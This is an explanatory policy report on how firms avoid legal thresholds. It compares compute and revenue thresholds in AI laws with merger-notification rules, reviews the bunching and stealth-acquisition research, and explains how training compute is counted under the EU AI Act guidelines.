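# How firms restructure around thresholds in AI law, and how merger control has closed similar gaps

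## Thresholds in AI law and in merger control

A legal threshold is a number above which a duty applies. Several recent laws on artificial intelligence use thresholds to determine which developers they cover, based on measures such as the amount of computation that went into a model or a company's annual revenue. Merger control, the law under which competition authorities review company acquisitions, usually before they close, has used thresholds for decades. Companies must report deals above a set size but not smaller ones. Some companies structure their deals to stay below the threshold, and competition authorities have responded with a series of new rules. AI developers now face similar thresholds, but there is little experience of how well these work in practice.

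### What a threshold is for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are very common. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

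Thresholds are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Officials can check a number far more easily than they can judge whether a company is dangerous or dominant. A company can work out in advance whether the law covers it, and budget for compliance. Thresholds also exempt small firms, for which paperwork costs more relative to their size. California's legislature gave this last reason in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), its law on the most advanced AI models, where it stated the aim of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (quoted from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation).

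One drawback of a threshold is that duties begin abruptly, while most risks, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, rise gradually. A model just under the threshold is about as risky as one just over it, but only the second model's developer has any duties. The threshold is also only a proxy for risk, since a legislature has to base it on something that can be measured.

Much therefore depends on what the legislature measures. Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four types, based on the developer (such as its headcount), the money or computation used to build the model, the model's abilities (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities), or its impact (such as its number of users). The EU's Digital Services Act uses an impact threshold to single out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

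They then ask when anyone can know the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers come later still. A duty about how to handle training data is not much use if the developer learns only after release that the law applied. On outside checking, they cite an earlier New York AI law that left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them. They warn that this can lead to widespread "null compliance", in which companies conclude that the law does not apply to them and nobody else can dispute it.

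They advised against generic thresholds based on the developer's size, because small companies can build very influential models (they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek), and recommended using computation, if at all, as a first filter that is easy to apply. Three months later California enacted a law that combines computation with revenue. Because the computation test comes first, the revenue test doesn't cover a supermarket chain that is trying out AI. But a developer with a very powerful model and few sales still escapes the heavier duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

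### Training compute

Training a model means running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time until its outputs improve. Each addition or multiplication of decimal numbers in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

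For a sense of scale, take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a good AI chip of the mid-2020s. Alone it would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand of them would need 116 days, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at their peak. Nobody spends that much computing time without a plan and a budget, and this makes the figure usable as a legal test. The companies that run the data centres may also be able to confirm it. (Which operations belong in the total is a harder question, because a finished model can owe a lot to earlier models and later rounds of training.)

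Compute is much weaker as a measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues note that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts, and that developers are shifting computation from training to when the model is used. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

### How merger notification works

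When one company agrees to buy another, their lawyers compare the deal with the notification threshold in each country where the companies do business. If the deal exceeds a threshold, the companies file a report with that country's authority and may not complete the purchase until the authority clears it or a waiting period ends.

In the United States they file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act and usually wait 30 days. Most deals get no further attention. If the agencies see a problem, they issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait, often by months. To block the deal, they have to go to court. The European Commission, which reviews the largest mergers under the EU Merger Regulation, can prohibit a deal by its own decision, subject to appeal. It has 25 working days for an initial review and another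 90 for difficult cases, and it can extend both.

Firms do not have to report a deal below the threshold, but the deal can still be unlawful, and the American agencies can sue over an acquisition of any size if they learn of it.

### The thresholds now on the books

The table gives the main thresholds as of December 2026. New York's law has been enacted but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The description of the law in Illinois, which followed California and New York in July, comes from Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

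| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text (an indicator in the Commission's guidelines) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
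| California SB 53, frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, plus more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
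| New York RAISE Act, frontier developer | As in California | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, large frontier developer | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than $500 million in annual revenue, plus a test of computing power | Risk frameworks, yearly independent audits | Signed July 2026 |
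| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life, monitor incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| US HSR Act | Deal worth more than $133.9 million | File and wait | 2026 figure |
| EU Merger Regulation, main test | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two parties | File and wait | In force |
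| EU Merger Regulation, alternative test | Combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion, EU turnover above €100 million for each of at least two parties, and minimum sales in at least three member states | File and wait | In force |

The merger rows omit some conditions. An American deal worth up to $535.5 million must be reported only if the buyer and the target also reach a certain size, and neither European test applies when every party makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. The FTC adjusts the HSR figures every year in line with the size of the economy, but the European turnover figures have not changed in over twenty years.

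The American AI rows could still disappear if federal law displaces the state laws ("pre-emption"). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft followed in September, which would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections for now, and considers a federal standard possible afterwards. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the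 duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the Act with no compute threshold. It did not change the Act's compute figures.

### What a developer gains by staying below

A firm's incentive to stay under a threshold depends on the duties that apply above it. California's compute threshold triggers fairly light ones. A frontier developer must publish each new model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, and can do so in the "system card" that many developers already publish with a model. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

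Crossing the revenue threshold brings heavier duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and departing from that framework is itself a violation. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

California's SB 53 provides civil penalties only for large frontier developers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini correctly describes. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) mentions penalties of up to $1 million per violation without limiting them to either tier. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has duties under the statute but faces no civil penalty for neglecting them, though an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's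 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is limited in the same way.

Even for large developers, the penalties are small. A company in that tier had revenue above $500 million by definition, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. No sensible company would turn away $50 million of sales to avoid that penalty. It might book the same sales through a sister company if that kept it under the threshold, which is presumably why the definition includes affiliates' revenue.

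Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the earlier version of New York's act defined large developers by compute and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment replaced the compute definition with California's revenue test and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also added a requirement that California lacks. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Rivals and journalists can then see who is missing from the list, which at least partly addresses null compliance.

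Illinois attaches heavier duties than California to the same $500 million revenue threshold. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) lists yearly independent audits among them, whereas California only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The Illinois law therefore gives developers more reason to stay under the threshold.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so developers have more to gain from avoiding its threshold. But that threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is only a presumption. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Act's Annex XIII allows the regulator to consider other factors too, such as the size of the data set or the number of business users. A developer who stops just short of 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot be sure of falling outside the rules, unlike one who stops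 just short of California's 10^26.

A firm that has to report a merger faces fees and weeks of delay at best, and at worst the authority blocks the deal. Firms therefore have a far stronger motive to avoid merger thresholds than any American AI law now gives them to avoid its own. This is a reason to expect firms to avoid AI thresholds less than merger history would suggest, at least while the penalties stay where they are.

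### Avoidance and breach

Companies can stay under a threshold in roughly three ways. They can split one transaction into several that each fall below it. They can restructure the deal so that the law counts something else or nothing at all, for example by taking a minority stake or a licence instead of buying the company. Or they can understate the figure. An AI developer could similarly split one training run into two, arrange for a model to formally belong to another company, or give a low estimate of its compute. These AI examples are hypothetical and aren't evidence that any developer has done this.

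Splitting and restructuring are often lawful. Under the HSR rules, an investor that buys into an American partnership or limited liability company has to report the purchase only if it gains control, which broadly means a right to half of the profits or half of the assets on dissolution. An investor that takes 49 per cent does not have to file, whatever the price. This is avoidance in the strict sense, because the investor lawfully stays below the threshold and does end up with less than control. A legislature that dislikes the result has to change the rule.

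Understatement is different, because the true figure is above the threshold and the duty applied all along. In 1996 Sara Lee, the owner of Kiwi shoe polish, paid $3.1 million to settle FTC charges that it had bought competing shoe-care brands from Reckitt & Colman five years earlier without filing the required report. Sara Lee had valued the assets below the reporting threshold of the time, and the FTC alleged that they were worth more. The FTC was therefore able to charge a breach of the existing rule. An honest mistake can also lead to a missing report, so enforcement often depends on how the company arrived at its figure.

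The American AI laws have a gap here, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lists training compute or revenue among the contents of the transparency report. A developer that concludes its model fell short of 10^26 operations does not have to tell the state or show its calculation. Merger control partly shares this weakness, since a company that thinks its deal is too small also files nothing. But the contract for an acquisition usually states the price, and the seller also knows it.

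## Measuring whether firms stay under a threshold

Companies that stay below a merger threshold file nothing, so the authority has no list of those that did so deliberately. Economists instead look for avoidance in the pattern of deals. If firms trim their deals to fit under a threshold, there should be more deals than expected just below it and fewer just above. Economists call this excess "bunching" and use the same method to study taxpayers who report income just below the level where a higher tax rate starts.

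Whether unreported deals do harm is a separate question from whether firms structured them to avoid reporting. A harmful deal can fall below a threshold just because the target is small. People often cite the same few studies as evidence of both avoidance and harm, although most provide much stronger evidence of one than the other.

### The bunching method

The researcher sorts deals by value into narrow bands and counts the deals in each. Small deals are more common than large ones, so the counts fall gradually as the value rises. The researcher then leaves out the bands near the threshold, where avoidance would distort the counts. A smooth curve fitted to the remaining bands and extended across the gap estimates how many deals there would have been near the threshold if no duty had started there. The researcher compares this estimate with the actual counts.

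Suppose the curve predicts 100 deals in the band just below the threshold and 95 in the band just above, but the data contain 130 and 65. The simplest explanation for the 30 extra deals below and the 30 missing above is that about 30 deals moved below the threshold, nearly a third of those that would otherwise have been just above it. Chance is an unlikely cause because, if deals arrive independently, a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), and the excess is three times that. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve, since a slightly different one might predict 110 deals below the threshold and cut the excess to 20.

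Several things besides undervalued or restructured deals could produce numbers like these. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, point out that authorities block some deals above the threshold and that firms never attempt others for fear of review. Either would reduce the number of deals above the threshold without adding any below, so the example would have 100 deals below and 65 above. The 30 extra deals below need another explanation, such as buyers picking smaller targets to stay under the threshold. This would produce the full pattern even if every price were honest, and a rule against undervaluation would not prevent it.

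Round numbers are another problem. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied what happened after the United States raised its threshold to $50 million, but decided not to test for a jump at the new figure. His online appendix explains that the data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only 5 to 10 in each nearby $100,000 interval he checked. Buyers and sellers like round figures, and the threshold was a round figure too. Placing those 293 deals on either side of the threshold will create a large jump there.

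### Deals just below the American threshold

Since 2005 the American threshold has changed every year and has usually not been a round number, which allows a much better test. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2021), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, examined acquisitions of US firms from 2001 to 2019. They found about 40 per cent more deals just below the threshold than expected, according to the paper's abstract. The excess moved with the threshold each year, which would not happen if it came from a habit of pricing deals at round figures.

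They also looked for bunching where avoidance could not cause it. Hotel and real estate deals are exempt from notification whatever their size, and they showed no bunching. Deals also did not cluster below the following year's threshold. These checks make it unlikely that a badly chosen curve produced the result.

The contracts suggest how firms stay under the threshold. Deals just below it were more likely to include an earnout, a part of the price that the buyer pays later if the business meets agreed targets. An earnout's value on the day of the deal is an estimate, and a low estimate can bring the total under the threshold. The buyers also paid smaller premiums for private companies and gave the sellers other benefits in return. They were more likely to keep the target's chief executive, extend its directors' insurance, and accept larger losses before claiming damages from the seller.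 The figure that the law counts therefore probably left out some of what the sellers received.

The study can't separate avoidance, where the deal itself changes because a seller really accepts less money in exchange for a job, from understatement, where a buyer misreports the deal by knowingly undervaluing an earnout. In an appendix, Wollmann had considered bunching likely on its face but noted that the HSR Act forbids manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification, with presumably very large penalties. Kepler and colleagues' results suggest that the prohibition has not stopped everyone. However, the 40 per cent figure applies only to a narrow band of deals, and most acquisitions are nowhere near the threshold.

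Bunching also seems to depend on how easily the parties can adjust the price. Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied acquisitions in which both companies were listed on a stock exchange, and found no bunching. A listed target has a public market value, its shareholders vote on the sale, and its board is usually more independent, so it is hard to arrange a low price in return for a good job for the founder. Buyers paid higher premiums for listed targets below the threshold than above it, the opposite of what undervaluation would produce. Avoiding review had a real but limited benefit for them. Aggarwal and Baxamusa report that in 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4 per cent of reported deals that were up to $50 million above the threshold.

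*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2020) examines whether established drug companies buy potential competitors in order to shut their projects down. After an acquisition, projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products (the same kind of drug working in the same way) had a development rate 23.4 per cent lower than other projects. The paper estimates that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of pharmaceutical acquisitions, or about 50 a year, are "killer acquisitions".

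That estimate doesn't depend on the HSR threshold. The three economists separately compared projects in deals just below the threshold with projects in deals just above it. Companies eventually launched 1.8 per cent of the drugs in the deals below the threshold and discontinued 94.6 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent launched and 83.3 per cent discontinued above it. Deals clustered below the threshold only when the target's projects overlapped with the buyer's, and the difference in launches disappeared when the economists repeated the test at an invented threshold.

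One would expect this pattern if buyers hid killer acquisitions from the FTC, but the numbers are small. A single launch among 56 projects would give a launch rate of 1.8 per cent, so a few drugs could change the result. Cunningham and colleagues call this part of their evidence "suggestive". *‘Killer Acquisitions’ Reexamined*, a critique published by the International Center for Law & Economics, calls the whole body of evidence ambiguous and drawn from a small portion of pharmaceutical acquisitions. The objection is strongest when people apply the drug results to technology companies, for which the critique finds mainly theoretical models.

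### What firms did when the threshold rose

Wollmann's 2019 study takes a different approach. In February 2001 the main American threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million, which suddenly exempted a large group of deals. He compared these newly exempt deals with larger ones that firms had to report throughout. His sample contained more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, and the appendix gives these yearly averages:

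| Average per year | Newly exempt deals, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt deals, 2002–2011 | Larger deals, 1994–2000 | Larger deals, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell by more than 90 per cent, while the number of such deals fell by only a quarter. The figures of 160 and 12 are approximate, because Wollmann had no FTC count for investigations of unreported deals and doubled the Justice Department's count instead, but the drop is too large for this to matter much. In practice, the agencies rarely investigated unreported mergers.

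To see whether firms also changed their behaviour, Wollmann separated mergers within an industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, from other mergers. Total merger numbers fell in both size groups after 2001, so he compared the trends in the two kinds. Same-industry mergers rose relative to other mergers among newly exempt deals, but not among larger deals. He estimates that the exemption led to about 324 more same-industry mergers a year. The proportional effect stayed at roughly a fifth to a quarter when he excluded deals above $150 million or the software industry.

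Firms did not have to restructure or reprice any of these deals to avoid filing. In 2003, a firm could buy a competitor for $30 million without reporting it. Most likely, some firms had held back from such purchases while they had to report them. A bunching test would miss this response completely because the deals it affected are spread across the whole range between the old and new thresholds.

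The extra mergers did not necessarily do harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold increased merger activity but objects to the conclusions people drew from it. Wollmann identified competitors by industry code, and these codes are so broad that two firms with the same code may never compete. Stapp cites research on 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, which found that in 52 of them the official industry was at least 100 times as large as the market in question. Firms may also have bought more small companies simply because doing so had become cheaper. The agencies blocked so few mergers (an average of 13 a year before the change and 9 after) that the data can't show whether the change affected that number.

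Stapp is right that the 2019 study does not show harm, and Wollmann had said so. The point about industry codes does less to weaken the finding that firms responded, because codes that mix competitors with non-competitors would normally make the two groups of mergers look more alike. The true response may therefore be larger than the estimate.

More recent work partly supports Wollmann. *The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) associates the higher threshold with more acquisitions within industries and more serial buyers. According to its abstract, the study compares more-exposed and less-exposed industries over two decades and finds sharply different responses in goods and services. It also reports a shift towards larger deals, which is odd if the cause was an exemption for small ones. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) says that many of the other countries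 that relaxed their notification rules show similar signs of unreported consolidation.

Unpublished deal values may explain part of the oddity. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023) found that 59.7 per cent of more than 123,000 American deals had no published value. After 2001 the number of such deals rose by nearly 50 per cent relative to deals with a published value. Lawyers warn clients that publicity can draw an authority's attention to a deal it would otherwise miss, so the parties to an exempt deal have a reason to avoid publicity.

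Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from company accounts. If a listed company reported spending $40 million in cash on acquisitions in a year and made only one, the price was about $40 million. Most of the prices he recovered this way were between $10 million and $100 million. Studies that rely on published values, including the bunching studies, leave such deals out. If firms mainly hide prices that are below the threshold, these studies may well understate bunching.

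### Harm from deals that nobody shaped

The best evidence of harm comes from kidney dialysis. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so a local market may consist of two clinics worth $3–5 million each. If one buys the other, local competition ends, yet the deal is far below the reporting threshold. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* studied about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. The FTC made the buyer give up clinics in nearly 90 per cent of the reported acquisitions that would have left a local market highly concentrated, but almost never when the acquisition was unreported, even if it created a monopoly.

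Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. Wollmann therefore looked at patients' health. After unreported acquisitions that greatly increased local concentration, survival rates fell by 2 percentage points, from 86 per cent, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points, from 64 per cent. Using a model of the industry, he estimated that requiring companies to report every deal would have produced health benefits worth about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million.

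The second figure leaves out what the companies would have spent on filing, though filing costs would have to be enormous to close the gap. Dialysis markets are also unusually small, so small deals matter more there than in most industries, which is a better reason for caution. Wollmann expects the benefits to exceed the costs in many other industries too, but doesn't test that in this study.

Aggarwal and Baxamusa's study covers listed companies in every sector except finance and utilities. Because they found no bunching, they could compare deals just below the threshold with deals just above it and treat the two groups as otherwise similar. They made the comparison within $50 million of the threshold, within $10 million, and before and after the 2001 change. Where firms do push deals under a threshold, this comparison is unreliable, because the deals below it include those that firms wanted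 to keep from review. The drug launch figures above have this weakness.

All three gave the same result. After unreported mergers, the combined companies spent less on research and investment, and obtained fewer patents, than companies after reported ones. Their competitors' profits and share prices rose, which is what one would expect if competition had weakened. The merged companies' higher profits could also have come from greater efficiency, since they had saved on regulatory costs, but then their competitors should have done worse.

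Unreported mergers were followed by less investment and innovation if the buyer had not yet been through a reported merger than if it had. Aggarwal and Baxamusa attribute this to companies behaving more carefully once the agencies know about them. If so, notification affects companies well beyond the deals that the agencies block.

Drug prices provide similar evidence. Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Mergers that Matter*, studied acquisitions of branded, patented drugs from 2007 to 2019. Deals below the disclosure threshold raised net prices by an average of 60 per cent, while the others led to a small, statistically insignificant increase. Feng and colleagues think this is probably because merger review screens out the worst deals.

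Some valuable companies also escape review because of how accountants measure them. For mid-sized deals, the American notification test depends on the target's assets and sales as well as the price, and a company's books usually leave out most of the software and patents it developed itself. A valuable start-up can therefore have almost no assets on its books. By Wollmann's figures, such a company could be sold for up to $404 million in 2022 without notification. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (2024) finds that a substantial number of acquisitions avoid review solely for this reason. This can happen without the firms doing anything to avoid review, and the remedy is to change what the law counts.

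In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to provide details of acquisitions from 2010 to 2019 that they had not been required to report. FTC staff presented the findings in September 2021. Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions* gives the total as 616 transactions above $1 million. The yearly number ranged from 43 to 79, according to National Law Review.

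The Mac Observer's *FTC Reveals its Study on Acquisitions From Big Tech* notes that 94 of the 616 deals exceeded the size threshold and may have qualified for other exemptions. It also reports that 79 per cent included deferred or conditional pay for founders and key employees. Kepler and colleagues found similar terms in deals just below the threshold, but such pay is also an ordinary way to keep people from leaving after a sale. The FTC counted deals and described their terms, but it did not estimate how many there would have been without a threshold. The total therefore doesn't show how many deals the companies shaped to stay below it, and it doesn't measure how many did harm.

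### The evidence on AI thresholds

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer sizing a model, a release or a company to stay under a compute or revenue threshold. The closest parallel is probably Facebook Marketplace, which fell below a user threshold in EU platform law after Meta took steps against its use by businesses.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers aren't deliberately staying under the thresholds. The laws are new, and a developer below California's compute threshold doesn't have to report that to the state. Even a suspicious figure would be hard to interpret. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations may have wanted to avoid the EU's presumption at 10^25, or it may have reached the end of its budget. Perhaps few developers bother to avoid the thresholds, since the American penalties are small.

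There are too few models for bunching to show whether developers stay under a compute threshold. Suppose researchers had compute figures for 40 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26. The band just below the 10^25 threshold, from 9 × 10^24 to 10^25, would then contain about 0.9 models on average. If developers bunched as strongly as the firms in Kepler and colleagues' study, it would contain about 40 per cent more, or 1.3, which is too small a difference to detect. For an excess of 40 per cent to be twice the usual random variation, the band would need about 25 expected models, and the whole range about 1,100.

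A wider band doesn't help much. One would expect about six models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and a 40 per cent excess would add two or three, which is roughly how much the count would vary by chance. The models are also not independent, since one developer often plans several sizes together. The typical size of a training run changes quickly, so a curve fitted to one year's models may be wrong for the next.

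Data on training compute are also much worse than data on mergers. A deal has a price, even if the parties sometimes hide it, but outsiders often have to estimate training compute from the hardware used or the size of the model. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, which could put it on either side of the EU threshold. Both compute thresholds are also round numbers that have not changed since they took effect, so researchers cannot repeat the test that made the American merger evidence convincing.

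Revenue is easier to measure, at least for companies that publish accounts. But very few developers have both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue close to $500 million, and a fast-growing developer may pass $500 million within months.

For now, documents from individual developers would be more useful than statistics. If a developer cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.5 × 10^24 shortly after its lawyers explained the EU rules, the plan and the legal advice would be strong evidence, though only from one case, that it was trying to stay under the threshold. Regulators would need the power to demand such documents from developers below the threshold, as the FTC demanded documents from the five technology companies.

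## Counting training compute

A developer can't tell whether its next model will cross 10^25 FLOP until it knows which operations to count. The EU AI Act sets the number and refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and one of the explanatory recitals before its articles gives a few examples of what counts. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

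### Two ways to calculate it

The first method starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training compute (C) is about six times the number of parameters (P) multiplied by the number of tokens (D), the words or pieces of words that the model processes in training. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models.

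This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, advises counting only the active parameters. A model with 10^12 parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token then has the same compute as a dense model with 10^11.

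The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation come to about 10^23 FLOP. Every operation counts the same, however precise the numbers involved. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer can save time and money by using them, but this doesn't lower its count.

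The two methods often disagree, by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates in Erben and colleagues' study. They recommended that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together). The Commission instead lets developers choose any method. A model estimated at 8.5 × 10^24 by one method and 1.19 × 10^25 by the other could therefore fall below or above the threshold, depending on which the developer chooses. The geometric mean would put it just above.

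### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 indicator, developers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks them to count, as a general rule, everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also lists specific cases:

| Computation spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning, and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
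| Generating synthetic data (training material written by a model) that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | No |
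| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff better methods | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Generating data can take far more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained by having it play Go against itself, searched many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP needed to train on it. Reinforcement learning also trains language models on their own attempts at problems, rewarding the successful ones. The Commission's general rule appears to cover the computation used for those attempts.

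The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. But the exemption does not exclude data that the developer generated itself, and it sets no date by which the data must have become public. In principle, a developer could publish its own synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Competitors could then use the data too, which would probably deter most developers. The Commission could close the gap by limiting the exemption to data that someone else generated.

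On merged models the Commission was stricter than its advisers. Erben and colleagues considered ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into one mixture of experts. They preferred to count only the largest model, because combining models may add little new ability, though they conceded that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the parts. (If a different company modifies a finished model, a separate test asks whether it used more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.)

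### A worked example

Training a dense model with 300 billion parameters (3 × 10^11) on 5 trillion tokens (5 × 10^12) takes 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 10 per cent below the EU threshold.

Now suppose 2 trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data that the developer generated with another model of the same size. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter that produce an output. The extra computation is therefore 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

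Small changes in how the developer obtained the data move the total a long way:

| Source of the 2 trillion synthetic tokens | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly accessible data | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Private, from a model a tenth of the size | 9.12 × 10^24 | No |
| Private, from a model of the same size | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, but the developer generated 8 trillion tokens and kept the best 2 trillion | 1.38 × 10^25 | Yes |

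The first and third rows could describe identical models trained on identical text. The only difference would be whether the public could download the data.

The hardware method is similarly sensitive to small changes in its inputs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second need about 52 days to perform 9 × 10^24 operations. At 45 per cent, they would perform 1.01 × 10^25 in the same time. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models, so a difference of five percentage points isn't unusual.

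### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer judges to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the estimate is 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the upper end of that range is 17 per cent above the threshold of 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

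Developers need some margin of error, especially for estimates they make before training. But the margin doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, because the Act's presumption depends on how much computation the developer actually used. A developer whose own records point to 1.1 × 10^25 can't report 9 × 10^24 on the grounds that the two figures are less than 30 per cent apart, because it would be understating its own best judgement of the total.

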